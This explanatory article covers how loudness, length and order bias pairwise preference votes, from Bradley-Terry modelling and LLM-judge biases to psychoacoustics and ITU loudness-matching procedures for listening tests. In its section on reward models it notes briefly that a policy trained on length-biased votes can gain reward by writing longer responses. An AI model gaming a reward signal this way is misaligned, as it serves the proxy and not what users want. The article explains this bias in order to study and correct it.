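# How loudness, length and other surface properties bias pairwise preference data

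## Pairwise comparisons and the properties that can skew them

In a pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two items, such as two versions of a song or two answers to the same question. Some comparisons also allow a tie. Audio engineers have long used the method to compare equipment and processing. AI companies now use it to learn which answers people like, and they train their systems on the results. The records of these choices are called pairwise preference data.

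Judges vote on the whole item, including how it is presented. Surface properties, such as playback level, length, formatting and position, are measurable features of that presentation. They are separate from the quality being compared, but they can still sway the vote. Louder sounds and longer answers tend to win, and the vote counts alone don't show whether a recording won because it was better or because it was played louder.

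### Collecting a vote

Every comparison needs a prompt or source, two items made from it, an instruction and a vote. In a listening test, the source might be a song and the items two compressed versions of it. For text, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, gave annotators a request and two responses labelled A and B. The annotators checked facts where necessary, then chose A, B or a tie on five criteria and wrote a reason for each choice. Each pair took 12 minutes on average. The votes varied greatly with the criterion. Annotators declared a tie in 94.6% of safety judgments but only 13.8% of judgments of overall quality.

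Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that people find it easier to compare two items than to rank a long list. A direct comparison can also separate items that would land in the same category on a like/dislike scale. However, the data have no zero point, so two judges can cast identical votes even if one likes every item and the other likes none.

Votes are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A useful model of votes therefore has to predict probabilities.

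### The Bradley–Terry model and its surface term

The most common such model takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each item a score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two items, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.4 gives 60%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

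Statisticians can add measured properties of the items to the formula. Cattelan's review cites work by Ellermeier, Mader and Daniel, who did this with sounds: they added roughness and sharpness to a Bradley–Terry model to learn which features made a sound unpleasant. With one surface property, the model becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the amounts of the property in each item (words, say, or decibels) and $\gamma$ is the judge's sensitivity to one unit of it. If $\gamma$ is zero, the property has no effect and the original formula returns.

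In a hypothetical example, item A is better than item B by 0.4, so A should win 60% of votes. But B is longer or louder, which gives it a surface advantage of 0.5. The sum inside the brackets is now 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so A wins only 47.5% of votes even though it is the better item.

Collecting more votes reduces random error but not the skew, so it makes the wrong ranking more likely. The random error in A's share falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 votes to half a point with 10,000, but the gap between 60% and 47.5% remains because every new vote is subject to the same skew. With 101 votes, A still comes out ahead by luck about 31% of the time. With 10,001 votes, the chance of that is below one in a million.

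Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved the general version for a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. When analysts leave out the surface term, each item's fitted score converges to its quality plus its surface bonus, and more comparisons do not remove the error. The researchers also demonstrated this with language models as judges, using sets of 30 answers of known quality, some of which they gave elaborate but empty phrasing. The votes of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, identified only half of the true top five answers, even after it had judged every pair.

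### From votes to a trained model

The votes affect more than the ranking because developers also train models on them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual sequence. Developers start with a language model that can follow requests and collect preferences between responses. They then fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. For each vote, fitting adjusts the network to reduce $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. The reward model can then score responses that no person has seen. Finally, the policy, the model that will answer users, produces responses, and reinforcement learning shifts it toward those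 with high scores.

The standard formula for fitting a reward model to pairwise preferences has no separate term for surface properties such as length. If length helped responses win comparisons, the reward model can learn to include length in its score, and the policy can then get higher reward by writing longer responses. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" for this kind of reason.

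*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the votes without a separate reward model. DPO has the same problem because its formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the score rewritten in terms of the policy's own probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Developers can also replace the human voter with an LLM judge, a large language model (or one that takes in audio) that rates or compares the items at much lower cost.

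### Confounds and mediators

Surface properties can affect a judgment legitimately, but they can also mislead. Suppose a listener compares two loudspeakers and the amplifier happens to drive one harder. The listener prefers the louder one, and the preference vanishes once someone equalises the levels. Level was a confound because it influenced the judgment and differed between the loudspeakers, so an observer would mistake its effect for an effect of quality.

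Suppose someone asks which documents a passport application requires, and one answer lists all four while the other lists only two. The first answer is longer because it is complete. Length is a mediator here, meaning a property through which a real difference in quality affects the preference. An analyst who subtracts the credit for length therefore also subtracts credit that the first answer earned by being complete.

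Xu and colleagues found that correcting for surface properties such as length helped on one dataset and did harm on another. LLMBar is a test set that includes pairs whose worse answer looks attractive on the surface. In one subset of such pairs, the judge GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer 40% of the time, while human labellers preferred it in only 13% of pairs. A correction for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people rated longer summaries higher, and a correction for length lowered recovery of the best summaries from 52% to 43%. The two results are not fully comparable, because the LLMBar correction was fitted using human labels and the SummEval one was not. The correlation between length and ratings also does not prove that length was a mediator.

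We cannot tell from the votes alone which case applies. In the invented example, where A wins 47.5% of votes, A may be better by 0.4 while B has a surface advantage of 0.5, or B may be better by 0.1 while the surface property has no effect. Both accounts predict the same votes. In general, adding $\delta z$ to every item's score and subtracting $\delta$ from $\gamma$ leaves every probability unchanged. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of votes from LLM judges and found that 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split between quality and surface effect. Separating the two requires a trusted label, an assumption, or a different design of the comparison.

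### Order effects and how to cancel them

Position is the easiest surface property to address by changing the experiment's design. It belongs to neither item, so the experimenter can show the same pair in both orders.

The effect itself is old. Gustav Fechner observed in 1860 that when people compare two weights, the order in which they lift them changes the verdict, and researchers have since found such time-order errors in judgments of loudness and brightness too, according to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*. A fixed order can distort a whole line of research. Several studies of how loud a self-triggered tone seems had always played that tone first. When the experimenters behind *Sensorimotor Integration Can Enhance Auditory Perception* varied the order, they found large order effects and concluded that the earlier work might have overestimated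 its result. (Their own comparison has a flaw: the pause between tones was longer when the self-triggered tone came second.)

LLM judges also show order effects, sometimes very large ones, with some favouring the first text and others the second. Across 27 runs in which a language model chose between two texts, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. People may be less biased by order when they can see both texts. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which randomised positions, humans chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

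Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, write the order effect as a constant $b$, positive when the judge favours whatever comes first:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b) \text{ if A comes first}, \quad \sigma(r_A - r_B - b) \text{ if A comes second}$$

A constant of this kind matters most when the two items are close. With $b = 0.5$, being in first position raises an evenly matched item's chance of winning from 50% to 62%, but an item that already leads by 3 goes only from 95% to 97%. Consistent with this, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports from earlier work that position bias in LLM judges is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality.

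Collecting votes in both orders and averaging the win rates nearly cancels the effect. If A is again better by 0.4 and $b = 0.5$, A wins 71.1% of votes when it comes first and 47.5% when it comes second. The average is 59.3%, close to the correct 59.9%, and A is back in the lead. The average falls slightly short because averaging win rates pulls them toward 50%, and the pull grows with the bias. At $b = 3$, the same pair would average only 51.8%. Averaging the quantities inside the brackets, 0.9 and −0.1, cancels the bias exactly and gives 0.4. For this reason, Cai and colleagues estimate $b$ explicitly and rank by the remaining scores.

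Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, describes what happens without this step. An earlier version of the paper had reported that a small network, using a language model's internal states, could pick the human-preferred reply about 95% of the time, but the test had always put the preferred reply first. On the full test set, the network scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. When both orders were scored together, it was right on 64.7% of pairs. Showing each pair in one random order would have prevented the inflated score, but accuracy would have been 57.1%, because the order bias would still have caused many wrong verdicts.

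Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of votes, but other designs need fewer. Psychologists often counterbalance across a whole experiment, so that each item appears equally often in first and second place. A function in Wickelmaier's software package for paired comparisons builds such a plan. The balance is perfect when the number of items is odd, since each item then has an even number of opponents. An analyst can estimate the order effect even when no pair appears in both orders. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the quality differences add up to zero, so the total remaining advantage of the first-placed items must be $3b$.

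Correcting for order does not remove bias from other surface properties, such as length, because they are the same in either position. When Xu and colleagues took majority votes over both orders, recovery of the best answers stayed at 61% because the judges still favored elaborate phrasing.

### The decibel

Playback level, like position, is something an experimenter can change without touching the recording's content. Its unit is the decibel (dB), which expresses the ratio between two levels on a logarithmic scale. For amplitude, the size of the swing in air pressure or voltage, the difference in decibels is

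$$20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{amplitude}_1}{\text{amplitude}_2}\right)$$

An increase of 6 dB roughly doubles the amplitude, and 1 dB raises it by about 12%. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding decibels multiplies the amplitude, so two 6 dB increases make 12 dB and roughly quadruple it. In the surface term above, if recording B plays 1 dB higher than recording A, then $z_B - z_A = 1$, and $\gamma$ is the advantage that one decibel gives.

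## Why the louder of two recordings tends to be preferred

When two copies of a recording differ only in playback level, listeners often prefer the louder one. One reason is that the louder copy seems to have more bass and slightly more treble. Turning up the volume raises every frequency by the same number of decibels, but the ear is less sensitive to low and very high frequencies, and this difference shrinks as the level rises. Quiet details in the louder copy are also easier to hear over the noise of the room.

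### How the balance of a recording shifts with level

In 1933, Harvey Fletcher and Wilden Munson of Bell Laboratories published measurements of how loud tones of different frequencies seem. Listeners compared each tone with a reference tone at 1,000 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). An equal-loudness contour joins the levels at which tones of different frequencies sound equally loud. The international standard ISO 226 contains the current contours, which are based on later experiments. The table gives points from three contours in the standard's 2003 edition; a 2023 revision changed the values by less than 1 decibel (dB). Levels are in dB above a standard reference close to the faintest sound people can hear.

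| Level of a 1,000 Hz tone | Equally loud 100 Hz tone | Equally loud 10,000 Hz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 64 dB | 54 dB |
| 60 dB | 79 dB | 73 dB |
| 80 dB | 92 dB | 92 dB |

To sound as loud as the 1,000 Hz tone, the bass tone needs 24 dB more in the top row but only 12 dB more in the bottom row. The gap for the treble tone barely changes, from 14 dB to 12 dB.

Suppose a recording contains a bass note at 100 Hz and a higher note at 1,000 Hz, which sound equally loud when they reach the listener at 79 dB and 60 dB respectively. Turning the volume up by 10 dB raises them to 89 dB and 70 dB. A 100 Hz tone needs only about 86 dB to match a 1,000 Hz tone at 70 dB, so the bass note now sounds louder. It sounds as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 74 dB, a gain of about 4 dB relative to the 1,000 Hz note. A note at 10,000 Hz would have gained less than 1 dB. If the volume rose by only 1 dB, the bass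 note would gain about 0.4 dB.

These figures are only a rough guide to music, because the experiments behind the contours used single steady tones in quiet surroundings. They also depend on which edition of the contours is used. *Loudspeaker Performance Evaluation Algorithm using Frequency Response Characteristic* uses older curves, in which an 80 Hz tone at 70 dB sounds as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 60 dB. In the 2003 contours, the 80 Hz tone needs about 82 dB to match the same 1,000 Hz tone.

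Some equipment makers compensate for the ear by boosting the bass as the listener turns the volume down. Stroud (2009) notes in *Loudness Compensation in Automobiles* that the contours imply a boost of as much as 30 dB at low listening levels. Stroud also ran a small blind experiment in which people chose the compensation they preferred. They boosted the bass, as expected, but also boosted the treble by a similar amount, which the contours don't predict.

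Background noise gives the louder copy a further advantage. If the hiss of a ventilation system hides everything below 35 dB in some range of frequencies, the fading end of a piano note is inaudible at 32 dB in the quieter copy but audible at 38 dB in the louder one. In a car, the noise is strongest at low frequencies, so it hides the bass first. People seem to compensate for this. In tests by Fraunhofer researchers, described in a press release on idw, participants set music louder and with more bass, on average, when driving noise was loud. Settings differed significantly between people, but each person's stayed very stable when they repeated the test on another day.

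### What listeners choose

Loudspeaker researchers encountered the effect early, because loudspeakers differ in how loudly they play the same signal. *A comparative study on different assessment procedures applied to loudspeaker sound quality* (Koehl and Paquier, 2013) cites a 1974 study by Alf Gabrielsson and colleagues for the finding that when two equivalent loudspeakers play at different levels, listeners can prefer the louder one.

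A later experiment by Gabrielsson's group, *Perceived sound quality of reproductions with different frequency responses and sound levels* (1990), helps explain why. Fourteen people with normal hearing listened over earphones to a female voice, jazz and pink noise (a steady hiss with equal energy in every octave), played with different frequency responses and at two levels. They rated each version for fidelity and on seven other scales, such as clarity, fullness and nearness. Frequency response, level or both significantly affected the ratings on every scale.

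The paper also summarises the earlier evidence that a higher level usually makes sound seem fuller, more spacious and nearer, and also sharper and brighter. Bouska's *In Double Blind testing, is louder perceived as better?* quotes this summary. Most people would count fullness, spaciousness and nearness as improvements in a recording. A listener who votes for "the fuller one" may not realise that the fullness came from the playback level. Sharpness is less welcome, so a higher level can also count against a recording.

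Experience may affect listeners' preference for louder recordings. Nousaine (2000), in *Less Is "More"*, cites a 1998 presentation in which Stroud showed that untrained listeners often consider more of anything in audio to be better, including loudness and equalization (boosting or cutting chosen frequencies). Nousaine concluded that independent professional evaluation was the best way to keep listening evaluations reliable. But the 1990 ratings also came from ordinary listeners, and neither source shows that training removes the preference.

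The evidence is more mixed when the items differ in content. Maempel and Gawlik (2009), in *The Influence of Sound Processing on Listeners' Program Choice in Radio Broadcasting*, studied the processing that radio stations apply to their sound. In the main experiment, under largely realistic conditions, listeners chose one of six audio items that differed in both content and processing. The effect of processing on their choices was small and not statistically significant. In a second experiment, listeners directly compared differently processed versions of the same material and clearly preferred some to others.

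These results are compatible because a constant advantage from processing, like a constant order effect, matters most when two items are otherwise close. Processing could therefore have had the same underlying effect in both experiments but been much harder to detect in the first, where the content also differed. Neither experiment isolates playback level, though, because broadcast processing can also change the bass and apply compression. A 2026 audit made a simpler comparison using speech, and listeners chose the clip played 6 dB louder 61% of the time.

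### The smallest change people can hear

For a steady broadband noise, listeners can detect a change in level of about 0.5 dB. For a 1,000 Hz tone, Davies's *Difference Limen for Level of Music* gives averages from six earlier studies: 0.9 dB when the tone is 50 dB above the faintest level the listener can hear, and 0.6 dB when it is 70 dB above.

Davies then measured the threshold for music. Trained listeners, all acousticians or acoustics students, heard music through loudspeakers at two levels and reported whether they heard a difference. A computer adjusted the gap between the levels after each answer until it found the threshold. The average threshold was 1.5 dB at a listening level of 65 dB and 2.1 dB at 70 and 80 dB, compared with the 1 dB that acousticians had typically assumed.

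The type of sound accounts for much of the spread. Steady noise stimulates the ear across the whole range of frequencies, so the listener can combine evidence from all of them. A quiet tone stimulates only a narrow region of the ear, but that region widens as the tone gets louder, which helps explain why listeners can detect smaller changes in louder tones. Music changes in level constantly, and the listener has to separate a deliberate change of 1 or 2 dB from those natural swings. In the uncompressed Mozart recording that Davies used, the gap between the loudest and quietest moments was about 16 dB.

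Davies compressed the gap in stages down to 8 dB to test whether reducing these swings made level changes easier to hear, but found no significant improvement. Only four listeners completed this part, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Davies suggests that finer details matter more, such as how fast the level changes and how complex the rhythm and harmony are. The rock track had a lower threshold than the two classical pieces (1.4 dB against about 2.5 dB), but that difference wasn't significant either.

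The smallest level change a listener can hear also depends on the task. Robjohns, in *What's the smallest audible change in level?*, says that skilled listeners can hear changes of 1 dB or more when a whole track becomes louder or quieter, and that less skilled listeners need 2 or 3 dB. But a skilled listener can hear a change of about 0.25 dB in the balance between two sounds in a mix. Robjohns was answering a reader who had a repeatable preference between versions of a mix in which a part such as the vocals differed by only 0.1 or 0.2 dB. A listener can compare the vocals with the rest of the mix, but when the whole track changes, the only comparison is with a memory of how loud it was before. Thresholds for balance are therefore a poor guide to how well people notice a change in overall playback level.

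### Does a difference of 0.2 dB sound like better quality?

A popular claim in audio is that a 0.2 dB difference, too small to notice as loudness, makes the louder item sound better. In a version quoted on an audio forum, the writer cites unnamed experiments and adds that stereo salesmen have long known the trick. Enjoy the Music's *How To Do A Proper Listening* makes a weaker claim, that very small level differences often sound "just slightly different" rather than louder or softer.

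No controlled study seems to support the stronger claim. Bouska searched for published research showing that louder equipment sounds better and found only anecdotes, such as salesmen turning up the more expensive models. In another forum thread, *What is the "just noticeable difference" in audio loudness?*, a participant asked for evidence that tiny level differences affect perceived quality and got the usual advice to match levels within 0.1 dB. These threads can't show that no such study exists, although people in both were looking for one.

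The hearing mechanism provides little support for the claim, because raising a recording by 0.2 dB gives a 100 Hz note an advantage of less than 0.1 dB over a 1,000 Hz note. That is well below even the 0.25 dB that Robjohns gives for changes of balance within a mix.

Blind tests give the claim little support either. In an A/B/X test, the listener hears two items, A and B, and then says which of them matches a third item, X. *Ten years of A/B/X Testing* summarises many such tests of audio equipment and finds that the results generally agree with known hearing thresholds. Listeners who had noticed a difference in casual listening often failed to show that they could hear it. But these tests measure whether people can tell items apart, and a weak preference could show up in votes even if nobody could reliably identify X.

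Casual reports are unreliable because people also hear differences where there are none. Nousaine (1991), in *Can You Trust Your Ears?*, examined blind listening tests from the previous 15 years. In every test where the analysis was possible, listeners were strongly inclined to report a difference in sound quality between identical sounds. So even if a listener correctly believes that two amplifiers differ in level, that difference may not be why one seemed better.

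A very small effect remains possible, because detection thresholds are averages and a difference below the threshold can still influence an occasional vote. The speech audit's rate of 0.61 corresponds to an advantage of about 0.45 in the Bradley–Terry model, or 0.075 per decibel. If the effect is proportional to the level difference, 0.2 dB raises the louder clip's chance of winning from 50% to about 50.4%. An experiment would need roughly 140,000 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting that, so an ordinary listening test can't rule it out. Such an effect would be far too weak for one person to notice when comparing two amplifiers.

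### Where the preference stops

The shift toward bass continues at high levels. Going from 70 to 80 dB at 1,000 Hz increases the relative loudness of a 100 Hz note about as much as going from 60 to 70 dB. But the engineer who mixed the recording chose its balance while listening at a particular level, so playback well below that level sounds thin, and playback well above it has more bass than the engineer intended. This suggests that each recording has a best level, at least for tonal balance.

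An informal experiment at a hi-fi show in Los Angeles had a similar result. Gamma Electronics' *How Loud Is Real?* reproduces a magazine article whose writer played recordings at various volumes with Ed Villchur of the loudspeaker company Acoustic Research and others. They agreed that music suddenly sounded more natural at a specific level, which varied somewhat with the recording. The comparison was uncontrolled, and the participants could have influenced one another.

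Koehl and Paquier (2008) provide better evidence in *Loudspeaker sound quality*. They asked 48 listeners, mostly sound engineering students or audio professionals, to compare four loudspeakers in pairs. In one session, the listeners could set each loudspeaker's level within 6 dB of a level that three experts had chosen. The volume controls started at random positions within that range, so a listener who left them alone would have ended up at the experts' level on average.

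The listeners chose higher levels than the experts, but the average increase was at most 2.2 dB for any piece of music. If louder had always been better, the average increases should have been much closer to the 6 dB limit. The experts' levels were already fairly loud, between about 73 and 81 dB. Individual settings varied, with a standard deviation of about 3 dB. The listeners chose about the same average level for all four loudspeakers, so adjusting the volume didn't give any loudspeaker a consistent loudness advantage.

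Distortion can make loudness a sign of poor quality. *Re: A problem about the relationship between perceived quality and loudness* (Masta, 2008) describes a double-blind magazine test of 17 amplifiers from 1975 and 1976. A panel of listeners turned each amplifier up to the maximum loudness they could tolerate, and the testers measured the sound level. Some amplifiers reached high levels without sounding annoyingly loud. Others sounded loud at lower levels, which the testers considered a bad sign. Masta recalled an explanation from the time: a weak amplifier distorts as it nears its maximum output, and listeners hear the distortion as loudness. A listener might therefore prefer a clean amplifier at a higher physical level to a distorting one at a lower level.

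Listeners usually prefer the quieter of two recordings of noise. Meunier, Van Eeckhoutte and Moore (2021), in *Loudness*, write that loudness is the main influence on how annoying a noise is, and that a louder sound is more annoying in most situations. Turning up a song may bring out bass and detail that the listener wants to hear, but turning up traffic noise mostly adds more of a sound they don't want.

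## How listening tests match loudness

Experimenters can keep playback level from swaying votes by playing both items equally loud. Then $z_A = z_B$, so the surface term in the Bradley–Terry formula, $\gamma(z_A - z_B)$, is zero however sensitive the judge is to loudness. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know $\gamma$.

### The procedure

A typical test goes through seven steps:

1. Measure the loudness of each item with the same meter.
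2. Convert the difference into a gain, the factor by which to multiply one of the signals.
3. Apply the gain.
4. Listen to the pair and correct any difference that the meter missed.
5. Set the playback volume and leave it there.
6. Hide which item is which, both from the listener and from whoever runs the session.
7. Randomise the order of the pairs and the order within each pair.

Suppose one clip measures −14 LUFS and another −20 LUFS. LUFS stands for loudness units relative to full scale, the largest value a digital file can hold. Readings are normally negative, and one nearer zero means a louder clip. One unit equals one decibel, so the first clip is 6 dB louder, and the gain that brings it down to −20 LUFS is

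$$10^{-6/20} \approx 0.50$$

The experimenter multiplies every sample of the louder clip by 0.50. Multiplying the quieter clip by 2 would also match their loudness, but its peaks might then exceed full scale and distort.

### How the meter works

Most loudness meters follow BS.1770, a standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The current version is *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023).

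The meter first filters the signal, because the ear is not equally sensitive to all frequencies. The filter, called K-weighting, raises the treble by up to 4 dB to imitate the effect of the listener's head on incoming sound. It also cuts the lowest bass.

Next, the meter squares the filtered signal in each channel and averages it over time. This gives the mean square $m_i$ for channel $i$. It then adds up the channels and converts the total to decibels:

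$$L = -0.691 + 10\log_{10}\sum_i G_i\, m_i$$

The weight $G_i$ is 1 for the left, right and centre channels. It is 1.41 for the surround channels, since sounds from behind can seem louder, and the meter leaves out the separate channel for low-frequency effects. The constant −0.691 cancels the filter's gain at 997 Hz. A full-scale tone at that frequency in one channel has a mean square of 0.5 before filtering, so it reads −3.01 LUFS. (The ITU writes the unit as LKFS, which means the same thing.)

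Pauses would pull this average down, so the meter also applies two gates, which discard quiet passages. It divides the recording into blocks of 400 milliseconds, each overlapping the last by 75%, so that a new block starts every tenth of a second. The first gate discards blocks below −70 LUFS. The meter then computes the loudness of what remains, and the second gate discards blocks more than 10 dB below that figure. If $J$ is the set of $|J|$ surviving blocks and $m_{ij}$ is the mean square of channel $i$ in block $j$, the final reading is

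$$L_{\text{gated}} = -0.691 + 10\log_{10}\sum_i G_i \left(\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} m_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose a person talks at −20 LUFS for half of a clip, and the other half contains only room noise at −35 LUFS. A plain average gives −22.9. The noise passes the first gate, but the second gate, now at −32.9, removes it, so the final reading is −20, the loudness of the voice.

Applying a gain moves every block and the second gate by the same number of decibels. Unless some blocks cross the fixed −70 threshold, the same blocks pass both gates and the reading changes by exactly the gain, so the experimenter can compute the gain in one step.

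### How well the readings agree with listeners

The ITU tested the algorithm against loudness matches made by listeners. They heard 336 sequences of music, speech, sound effects and other programme material, and turned each one up or down until it seemed as loud as a reference recording of a woman speaking English. The first round compared ten commercial meters with a simple average of the filtered signal's energy. The simple average did best, although some meters based on detailed models of hearing were statistically tied with it.

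Some competitors suspected that the recordings were too limited to reveal the simple measure's weaknesses. The organisers invited them to submit harder recordings, and two did. The algorithm that became BS.1770 still correlated at 0.985 with listeners' matches on the new recordings, and at 0.977 across all 336 sequences.

With a correlation of 0.977, the typical error around the best-fitting line is about 21% of the standard deviation of the sequences' loudness, so the error in decibels depends on how much their loudness varied. If the standard deviation were 5 dB, the typical error would be about 1 dB. The ITU warns that a reading is only an estimate of perceived loudness, and that the algorithm is generally unsuitable for pure tones.

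Individual listeners vary much more. Geluykens, Müllner and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of an Equal Loudness Paradigm to Stimuli, Environment and Participants*, asked people to adjust a steady noise until it was as loud as a recording of outdoor sound with the same average spectrum. The standard deviation of the settings ranged from 3.9 to 5.5 dB across groups and conditions. Part of this spread came from combining different recordings and starting levels, rather than from disagreement between people. In the team's earlier work, settings had differed by more than 4 dB depending on whether the noise started too loud or too quiet, so in this study participants made every match from both directions.

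Part of the paper's evidence that the method is robust is weak. In one test with only 16 participants, acoustics experts and the others differed by 2.8 dB on average. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers estimated that the test had about a 31% chance of detecting a real effect.

The choice of reference sound also affects accuracy. In *Evaluation of Designs for Loudness-Matching Experiments*, Skovenborg and Nielsen (2004) had four people with audio engineering training match the loudness of 20 sounds in every pairing, then used subsets of the matches to simulate smaller experiments. Using a 1,000 Hz tone as the only reference gave less accurate results. Spreading the matches across many pairs, so that each sound appeared about equally often, was considerably more accurate even with only a few extra matches. Each match estimates the difference between two sounds'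 loudness levels, and a statistical fit similar to the Bradley–Terry model uses these differences to estimate a level for each sound.

Two versions of the same recording should be easier to match in loudness than speech and jazz, or traffic and steady noise, because their content is identical. Even so, these results support using several listeners in step 4 and starting some adjustments above the matching level and others below it.

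### When two measures give different matches

Loudness matching reduces each recording to one number, which depends on how it is computed. Suppose two versions of a song have equal energy around 1,000 Hz, but one also has the same amount of energy around 100 Hz. With K-weighting, the version with bass measures 2.2 dB louder. With A-weighting, an older filter that discounts bass much more heavily, the two measure within 0.1 dB of each other. An experimenter who matched them by A-weighted level would therefore leave a gap of about 2 dB on a BS.1770 meter. The ITU's *General methods for the subjective assessment of sound quality* (2019) warns that A-weighted measurements of wideband signals do not necessarily reflect perceived loudness, especially when parts of the playback system cover different frequency ranges.

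Differences in dynamics have a similar effect. If one clip stays at −20 LUFS and another spends equal time at −17 and −40, both measure −20 when averaged over their full length. Gating excludes the quiet half of the second clip, which raises its reading to −17. Matching the two clips therefore requires no adjustment under the ungated measure but 3 dB under the gated one. The right measure depends on whether listeners judge the clip by its loud passages or by the whole.

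Two versions with different amounts of bass can also match in loudness at one volume and differ at another, because turning a recording down makes its bass sound weaker relative to its higher notes. K-weighting is the same at every playback level, so the change would not appear in the meter readings. The experimenter should therefore check the match by ear at the volume used in the test.

When software separates speech from background noise, the resulting recordings may need to be matched for remaining noise as well as loudness. Strauss, Torcoli and Edler (2022), in *Improved Normalizing Flow-Based Speech Enhancement Using an All-Pole Gammatone Filterbank*, found that different systems' outputs for one recording ranged from −17 to −24 LUFS, although the noisy input and the clean speech both measured −22.8. The systems also left different amounts of noise behind. Suppressing more noise often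 damages the voice, so without the noise match, listeners would have had to weigh a quieter background against better speech.

To make the noise equal, the researchers subtracted each system's output from the noisy input to get the background the system had removed. They mixed this background back in, adjusting its level until the pauses between words were as loud as in a common reference, which was clean speech with the background noise turned down by 30 dB. They then set every complete version to −23 LUFS.

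Matching the residual noise makes it easier to compare voice quality, but a system no longer gets credit for removing more noise. If users care about noise, the residual noise is a mediator, and matching it removes part of the quality difference. The experimenter has to decide what the test should measure before choosing what to match.

### What the ITU requires, and how close is close enough

The ITU's strictest rules for listening tests are in *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (BS.1116, 2015), which covers defects that listeners might miss under looser conditions. Before the test, a group of skilled listeners agrees on the relative loudness of the excerpts, so that one volume setting works for all of them. The experimenter also calibrates each playback channel with a test signal to 78 dB (A-weighted), within 0.25 dB. This tolerance applies to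 the playback equipment and doesn't guarantee that two items are equally loud. If listeners change the volume during the test, the test report must say so.

Tests for larger defects use BS.1534, better known as MUSHRA ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"). Listeners rate several versions of an excerpt on a scale from 0 to 100, as described in the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Playback is calibrated as in BS.1116. Listeners may raise or lower the volume by up to 4 dB during a session, but not within a single item, since that could make one version louder than another.

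The ITU's BS.1284 covers a wider range of tests. When a test compares loudspeakers or headphones, the ITU requires the systems to be "accurately matched in loudness" but gives no figure in decibels.

The usual advice for amplifiers and other electronics is to match levels within 0.1 dB. That figure does not come from these ITU rules, and its origin is unclear, but it makes sense as a safety margin. It is one-fifth of the 0.5 dB change that listeners can detect in steady broadband noise, and less than half of the 0.25 dB that Robjohns gives for a change of balance within a mix. Experimenters can achieve it in practice by playing a test tone and adjusting the gain until the output voltages agree within about 1.2%.

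Loudspeakers differ in frequency response, so two that match within 0.1 dB on a test tone can differ by much more on music.

Small loudness mismatches have small effects on preference votes. The speech audit described earlier implied an advantage of 0.075 per decibel in the Bradley–Terry model. If that rate holds for small differences, a 1 dB mismatch moves an even contest from 50% to 51.9%, and a 0.1 dB mismatch moves it to 50.2%. Like an order effect, a 1 dB mismatch matters mainly when the two items are nearly equal.

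### Does it matter who sets the level?

People normally choose their own volume, but they can't when a listening test presets the level. Koehl and Paquier (2013) tested whether this difference affects listeners' judgments. In one of their three sessions, 48 listeners set the levels of four loudspeakers themselves. All three sessions used paired comparisons and the same three pieces of music: an orchestral work, a song with acoustic guitar, and a piano solo.

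| Session | Excerpts | Listening | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 seconds | One loudspeaker after the other | Matched in advance |
| 2 | About 30 seconds | Free switching | Matched in advance |
| 3 | About 30 seconds | Free switching | Set by the listener |

To match the loudspeakers' loudness, the researchers first adjusted each one until pink noise measured 80 dB at the listener's seat. Three experts then checked the match by ear, using the music. For any one excerpt, the loudspeakers' measured levels still generally varied by less than 1 dB.

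An opaque screen that let sound through hid the loudspeakers. Their positions changed from listener to listener, so that the panel as a whole heard each of the 24 possible arrangements twice. This mattered because position affected the ratings almost as much as the choice of loudspeaker did. Listeners preferred whichever loudspeakers were in front of them to those at the sides.

In each session, listeners compared all six pairs of loudspeakers on each excerpt and marked their preference on a continuous scale. The researchers added up these preferences to give each loudspeaker a score from 0 to 3.

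The ratings were very stable across the three procedures. One loudspeaker always came last, significantly below the other three, which were rated close together. The procedure did affect how well listeners could distinguish those three. When listeners set the level themselves, they rated one of the three significantly higher than the other two. In both sessions with preset levels, ratings averaged over all the music did not distinguish the three.

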